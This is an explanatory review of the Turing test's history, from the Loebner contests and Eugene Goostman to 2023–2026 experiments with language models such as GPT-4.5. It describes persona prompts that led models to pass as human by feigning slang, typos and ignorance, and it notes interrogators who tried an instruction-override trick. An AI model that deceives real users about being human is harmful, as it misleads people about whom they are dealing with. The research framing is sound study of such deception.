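Turing gave his estimate of at least 100 years after Newman said that he would like to attend such a match and perhaps make up some of the questions. This was a harder task than the one forecast for 2000, because nobody mentioned a five-minute limit and Newman, who had worked with computing machines since the war, was not an average interrogator. The freedom to ask anything cannot explain the much later date, since the interrogator in the 1950 paper could also ask about almost anything. Because the two predictions concern different tasks, they do not contradict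 each other, and Copeland cannot use the later one to show what error rate Turing would have accepted after five minutes with an average interrogator.

Turing may also have become more cautious. Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum that a BBC producer who met him in 1950 found him reluctant to talk along the lines of the *Mind* paper and suspected that readers had received it badly. The speakers in 1952 read from prepared scripts, so the figure of 100 years was not a slip of the tongue.

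### The first Loebner contest and Shieber's critique

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston held what its organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded the contest's prize. Shieber (1994), a referee at the event, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organisers knew that no program could pass as human under free questioning, so they limited each witness, whether program or person, to one topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". Ten judges questioned six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. Two more people were due to take part, but their computers failed to connect. Each judge then ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

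The judges took a program for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts, or 13 per cent. Five of those eight verdicts went to Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation" and which fooled half the judges. If only the percentage mattered, the program would have reached both the forecast level and the chance level in 1991.

Weintraub's program often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed, a technique from ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It worked because the program's topic was whimsical conversation, so even nonsense was on topic. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients, since people with paranoia are expected to give irrelevant and evasive answers. Three of the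 judges in Boston also mistook a human, Cynthia Clay, for a computer when she answered questions about Shakespeare. At least one of them thought no human would know so much.

Shieber objected that limiting the subject of a conversation hardly limits the abilities it requires. The limits were also unclear. If the topic is Washington, a question about marmosets in the city's zoo seems natural, but one referee thought such questions were off topic.

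Shieber's larger complaint was that the full test lay far beyond the technology of the day. He imagined a yearly contest for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first year. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress. Shieber contrasted this with a real prize for human-powered flight, which an industrialist offered in 1959 and a team won in 1977. That prize worked because the task was only just beyond existing technology. Shieber was right about the incentives. Weintraub used the same strategy to win again in 1992, on the topic "men vs. women", and the language models that later did well in the game came from general research on predicting text, not from the contest.

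### Dartmouth, 2000

The closest match to Turing's experiment in the year he named was the Loebner contest that the philosopher James Moor coordinated at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire early in 2000. By then the organisers had stopped restricting the topics, and six programs and four people took part. Turing had predicted that judges would be right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), in The Dartmouth, reports that the contest's judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen.

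One question that worked well was what the letter M looks like upside down. A person can picture the answer, but a program that reacts to keywords can answer only if its programmer anticipated the question. Moor said the machines often missed the point of the judges' questions.

The 91 per cent is an average over all the witnesses, so it does not show how often judges misidentified the best program, Richard Wallace's ALICE. Some of the errors were judges mistaking people for computers, which happened at least once to three of the four people. The format should have helped the machines, since the judges did not have to choose between a program and a person side by side. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, concluded that the contest had disconfirmed the prediction, and added that no serious competitor from artificial intelligence research was on the horizon.

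ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* describes the 2003 contest in Guildford, where nine judges talked with each witness for five minutes and the programs failed again. The contest changed from two-party to three-party play in 2004 and ran for the last time in 2019. No program won the larger prize that Loebner had promised for one that judges could not tell from a person.

### Reading and the Royal Society

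The University of Reading hosted the Loebner Prize in October 2008. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, describe using two-party tests in the preliminary round and three-party tests in the final. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reports that the best of the five finalists fooled 3 of 12 judges, or 25 per cent. Each of the others fooled at least one, according to Strickland (2008) in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*. Fooling one more judge would have raised the winner's rate to 33 per cent, but twelve verdicts give a very imprecise estimate of how often a program fools judges, since three errors in twelve are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent.

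Warwick and Shah ran a larger experiment at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Thirty judges each played five three-party games, one against each of five programs, for a total of 150 games. In each game, the judge typed to both witnesses at once on a split screen for five minutes. The judges included two actors, a lord, and a professor of artificial intelligence, although Turing had asked for non-experts. Judges failed to identify a program called Eugene Goostman as the machine in 10 of its 30 games, or 33 per cent, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

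Even by Warwick and Shah's own standard, the result depended on a single verdict, because they required more than 30 per cent and nine errors in thirty would have been exactly that. The score sheets also allowed judges to mark a witness "unsure", and Warwick and Shah counted a game as an error whenever the judge could not say for certain which witness was which. Turing's rules require the interrogator to choose, and a judge who is unsure and has to guess will be right about half the time. If only two of the ten judges whose games were counted as errors were unsure, the expected number of errors under Turing's rules would be nine.

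Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. His age and nationality helped explain his ignorance and flawed English, and made it less odd when he ignored a question. When one judge asked what he had eaten for breakfast, he complained of "the third degree" and refused to answer. When another asked his weight, he said his grandfather had taught him not to disclose such things. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, mention that the judges knew the hidden people might include children and non-native speakers, which must have made the boy more believable.

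When questioners made no such allowances, the program was easy to recognize as a machine. Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, and it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant. One of the contest's judges told Shieber, who quotes this conversation, that the delays were long and estimated that people managed only four or five exchanges with each witness.

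The organisers had a reasonable defence. Turing had specified five minutes of questioning and allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", which Proudfoot says would include pretending to be a foreigner. The judges could ask about anything as long as they were courteous, and they could compare the program directly with a person. Warwick and Shah also described the five-minute game as the beginning of what Turing had in mind, and expected longer tests as the technology improved. In Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges*, Warwick credited the program's success to its light-hearted replies and humanlike errors.

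So the pose was within the rules, but it led judges to compare the program with a child writing in a foreign language, from whom they expected much less than from a fluent adult. Goostman narrowly reached the forecast level. It fell short of the chance level, since the judges identified it in two thirds of its games. The third standard was not tested, because nobody played the man–woman games it requires. Copeland denied that Goostman had passed, but was willing to say that Turing's prediction was coming true a few years late.

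The result also complicates the verdict on 2000, because Turing predicted only that it would be possible to programme computers to play this well. According to Shieber, Goostman relied on the same tricks as ELIZA, so a programmer could have written it in 2000 without any new discovery. Anyone who takes the Royal Society result at face value can therefore argue that the forecast was literally true, even though nobody had written such a program by then. Shieber even thinks one could argue that ELIZA had fulfilled it some 35 years early. But ELIZA's users were not trying to catch a machine, while the judges at Dartmouth were, and they were seldom wrong. Ten doubtful verdicts from 2014 are too few to outweigh that evidence. As far as the contests can show, Turing's date was too early, because nobody in 2000 knew how to write a program that would mislead an attentive adult three times in ten.

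## Tests of large language models from 2023 to 2026

From 2023, most of the machines in these tests were large language models, which compose their replies instead of picking from lines a programmer wrote. Researchers also began recruiting hundreds of ordinary people as interrogators, and one online game drew more than a million.

That game, "Human or Not?", ran in 2023. A player chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner and then said whether it was a person or a machine. Players were right in 68 per cent of all games but in only 60 per cent of those against a machine, according to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), so they took the machine for a person 40 per cent of the time. In a five-minute two-party test that Jones and Bergen reported in 2024, interrogators took OpenAI's model GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time. They took real people for human 67 per cent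 of the time, according to *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), so they did slightly better than guessing.

A three-party test is harder for the machine because the interrogator can put the same question to both witnesses and compare their answers, rather than comparing a single witness with a general idea of how people write. The machine also no longer benefits from interrogators who tend to call every witness human. Jones and Bergen note that in earlier three-party tests, interrogators had identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

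### The San Diego experiment

Jones and Bergen posted the results of their own three-party test in 2025 and published them, with a longer follow-up, in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters, and then judged which one was human. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. The median round lasted 4.2 minutes.

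Jones and Bergen tested two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, with two prompts each. In the shorter prompt, they told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as the rules and recent news. In the persona prompt, they also asked it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose the persona prompt and these models after trying five prompts and seven models. They included ELIZA, a weak chatbot, as a check.

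The error rates over 1,023 games were as follows.

| Machine witness | All games | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona prompt | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona prompt, both models were far above the 30 per cent Turing had forecast in both groups. Without it, they exceeded 30 per cent overall but not among the students. The conditions were close to those Turing had named, with five minutes of free questioning by people who were not experts. The games with the persona prompt are much better evidence that a computer can play as well as Turing predicted than Eugene Goostman's ten doubtful verdicts are, and they came about 25 years after Turing's date.

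GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt also did better than chance in both groups. Interrogators chose it as the human over a real person almost three times in four. Llama's 45 per cent among the students was consistent with guessing, but it did better than chance with the online participants. The students could tell both models from people when the models had no persona prompt.

ELIZA's result shows how low the forecast level is. ELIZA mostly repeats the user's own words, yet it fooled the online participants in 20 of 73 games, and two more errors would have taken it past 30 per cent, the level Turing expected after fifty years of progress. ELIZA was decades old by 2000, but its score in the 2020s is a poor guide to how it would have done then, so it does not show that his prediction was right. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect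 of an AI. People who had never used a polite modern chatbot would have had no reason to treat rudeness as a sign of a human.

Prompting raises the question of whether the model or the person who wrote the prompt deserves the credit. Jones and Bergen answer that every machine needs instructions of some kind, and that without any a language model would admit to being one. This is a good answer with respect to the prediction, because Turing forecast what it would be possible to programme computers to do, and a persona prompt is a short program in English. But the models failed with the students when given only the bare instructions, which suggests, as Jones and Bergen concede, that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would look human.

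To see whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 new online participants, who had to use the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt. The error rate was 59 per cent for GPT-5, 56 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for ELIZA. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before but still did no better than chance against the language models. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant.

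### Small talk, slang and typing errors

Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and asked about feelings, opinions or humour in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Asking about human experiences or the weather was among the least effective approaches, probably because models are trained on many descriptions of both. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for breaking a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

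Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style, such as a typing error or a casual phrase. The persona prompt gave the model this style. Ignorance was a better clue, since interrogators who judged someone human because the witness didn't know something were right more often than most. To pass as human, a modern model has to hide much of what it knows, whereas Turing's machine only had to get some sums wrong on purpose.

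The students were harder to fool than the online participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they could ask about slang or lunch spots on the campus they shared with the human witness. But they did better with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people reliably better at the game.

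### The Canterbury experiment and the man–woman baseline

At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result. They tried to follow the 1950 rules as closely as possible, so they set no time limit and also ran the game between a man and a woman. They ran each version 37 times, with new players every time. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, an error rate of 3 per cent.

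In the man–woman games, 16 of the 37 interrogators were right. The baseline error rate was therefore 57 per cent, although with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 71 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo failed by this standard as clearly as by the others. Temtsin and colleagues observe that the baseline did not differ significantly from 50 per cent, and suggest that future experimenters could skip the man–woman games and use 50 per cent instead. GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt met this standard too, if interrogators in San Diego would have been wrong about as often in man–woman games. This comparison is only rough because nobody measured the baseline there.

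The difference in time limits may not explain the gap between the two experiments. Temtsin and colleagues' games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators did no better against Llama in 15 minutes than in five. Temtsin and colleagues also found no effect of a game's length on the verdicts, though interrogators made only one error in the machine games, so an effect there would have been hard to detect.

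The difference in models matters more, because GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen had found that even the later GPT-4o did badly without a persona. But it can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o still fooled 17 per cent of the San Diego students. At that rate, judges would make one error or none in 37 games in only about one experiment in a hundred.

The prompt probably explains much of the rest. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university, to write at most two sentences in formal language, and to make frequent grammatical errors, though few students chat like that. They also told it to pause before answering, which a model that only produces text cannot do. Unless their software imposed the pause, as the software in San Diego did, fast replies may have exposed the machine. The setting could also have helped the interrogators, who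 sat in a separate room with a laptop for each witness and had rehearsed the procedure. Measuring how much each factor contributed would require running a newer model with a better prompt in the Canterbury laboratory. The experiment showed that one model with one prompt was easy to catch, a much narrower finding than Temtsin and colleagues' conclusion that recent claims for language models are unsupported.

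### A test in Finnish

A test in Finland in May 2026 dropped the time limit and used a persona written by a language model instead of a person. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the experiment to a language model and asked it for a prompt. The resulting prompt was to play a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, forgets details and avoids sounding too balanced. They gave this prompt to ChatGPT 5.2, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer.

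Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, because there is far less Finnish than English to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In 36 games, which lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, 17 interrogators judged correctly, 16 judged incorrectly, and 3 were too unsure to be counted as either.

Colloquial Finnish misled interrogators the most. They cited it as a sign of a human in 23 of their verdicts on single answers, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct. Interrogators did better with questions that exploited known weaknesses of language models.

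Thirty-three definite verdicts are too few to show that the model was as convincing as a person. They are compatible with an error rate from about 32 to 65 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent Turing forecast but could be well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The experiment included no weak chatbot to show that these interrogators could identify a machine. The format also helped the model, because each question went to both witnesses and their answers appeared together at similar length, so interrogators could not use speed or length to identify it. The experiment does weaken the suspicion that language models succeed only in English and only when a researcher writes their role.

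### Differences that interrogators miss

If people can't tell two kinds of text apart, the texts may be alike, or the people may be missing the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these possibilities with 3,824 human interrogators. Each read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two answers to it, one from a person and one from a model. They had to pick out the human answer or the machine's.

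Zhao and colleagues measured success by sensitivity, a score that is zero for someone who guesses. When people looked for the human answer, their sensitivity was 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5, although the differences between the model's answers and people's had shrunk only a little. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition could still separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 itself had a sensitivity of about 2.0 as the interrogator.

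A score of 50 per cent in a three-party test shows at most that those interrogators could not distinguish the machine from a human, although Jones and Bergen claim that such a machine is indistinguishable from one. Turing's prediction requires no more than this, because it was about an average interrogator. Zhao and colleagues used written answers rather than live conversation, so the clues in their study might not expose a model that makes typing errors on purpose.

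### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

A much stricter test is due by the end of 2029. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, and the winner's chosen charity gets the proceeds.

Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four witnesses from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A computer exactly as convincing as the people would have only somewhat more than an even chance of meeting the ranking rule in any one trial, because it has to finish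 in the top half. The length of the interviews matters more than the ranking rule, since it lets a judge return to earlier answers, set long tasks and look for contradictions.

Barnett (2020) posed a question about this wager, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test?*, on the forecasting website Metaculus, where forecasters have put the chance at 85 per cent. The San Diego games can't settle the bet, because their longest conversations lasted an eighth of the time the rules require.

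Another way to make the game harder is to ask the machine to imitate a specific person. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a language model ten years of one co-author's messages and invited 20 of the co-author's friends and colleagues to tell the model from the real person. They could chat for up to ten minutes on a set topic, and the rules barred personal questions unrelated to it. Thirteen chose correctly, an error rate of 35 per cent. With 20 games, this is compatible with a true rate between 18 and 57 per cent.

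### Intelligence, humanlikeness and expectations

The persona prompt is the best evidence that the error rate does not measure a machine's intelligence. Prompting GPT-4.5 to act as a shy young person who uses slang raised the error rate from 36 to 73 per cent, although the model was the same. ELIZA also scored about the same as GPT-4o, a more intelligent system.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness. They suggest that in 1950 a machine would have given itself away mainly by its lack of intelligence, and that now it more often does so by its manner. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen says that the issue is no longer "raw brainpower". But humanlikeness can't be quite what the test measures either, because interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did real humans. An interrogator compares the witness with an idea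 of how people write and an idea of how machines write. A machine can fit the first idea better than an actual person does, and avoid fitting the second. The Finnish interrogators who trusted colloquial language had an outdated idea of what machines could write, which helped the model seem human.

Jones and Bergen dispute that the models won by tricks. They argue that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with, which superficial features alone could not achieve. But such features could be enough if interrogators treat slang as proof of humanity, because a machine that used it would then beat any human who wrote in full sentences. A better reason to think that ability matters is that interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time and Llama 56 per cent, although both had the same persona prompt. The difference must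 come from the models, and a program that couldn't follow a conversation would gain little from a persona.

So success requires considerable competence with language and a manner that suits the interrogators of the day. On the inductive view of the test, success is therefore evidence of intelligence, but weaker evidence than Turing hoped for when he imagined examiners probing a sonnet line by line. Few of the interrogators tried this. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, reports that an article in *Science* in August 2026 called for new measures of progress that do not take human likeness as the standard.

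### Speaking of machines thinking

Turing also predicted that one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast is about how people use words, so an opinion poll would be a sensible way to test it. Without a poll, one can look at how companies and researchers write.

Companies use the word "thinking" freely. In 2025 OpenAI called one version of its model GPT-5 Thinking, and a user can say that a chatbot is still thinking without expecting anyone to object. Researchers are more careful with such words. Wellyanto and colleagues built a machine to imitate a person and asked whether it could "think like me", but still put quotation marks around "understanding" when they described what language models do. Temtsin and colleagues put quotation marks around "think", and objected to inferring that a machine thinks because it passes the test.

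Open disagreement is also easy to find. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, grants that language models have by many measures passed Turing's test and can write a sonnet on demand, but argues that fluency is not enough to make them intelligent. Turing was right that it would become ordinary to speak of machines as thinking, though this happened later than he expected. But anyone who seriously claims that a machine thinks should still expect to be contradicted, often by people who work with such machines every day.
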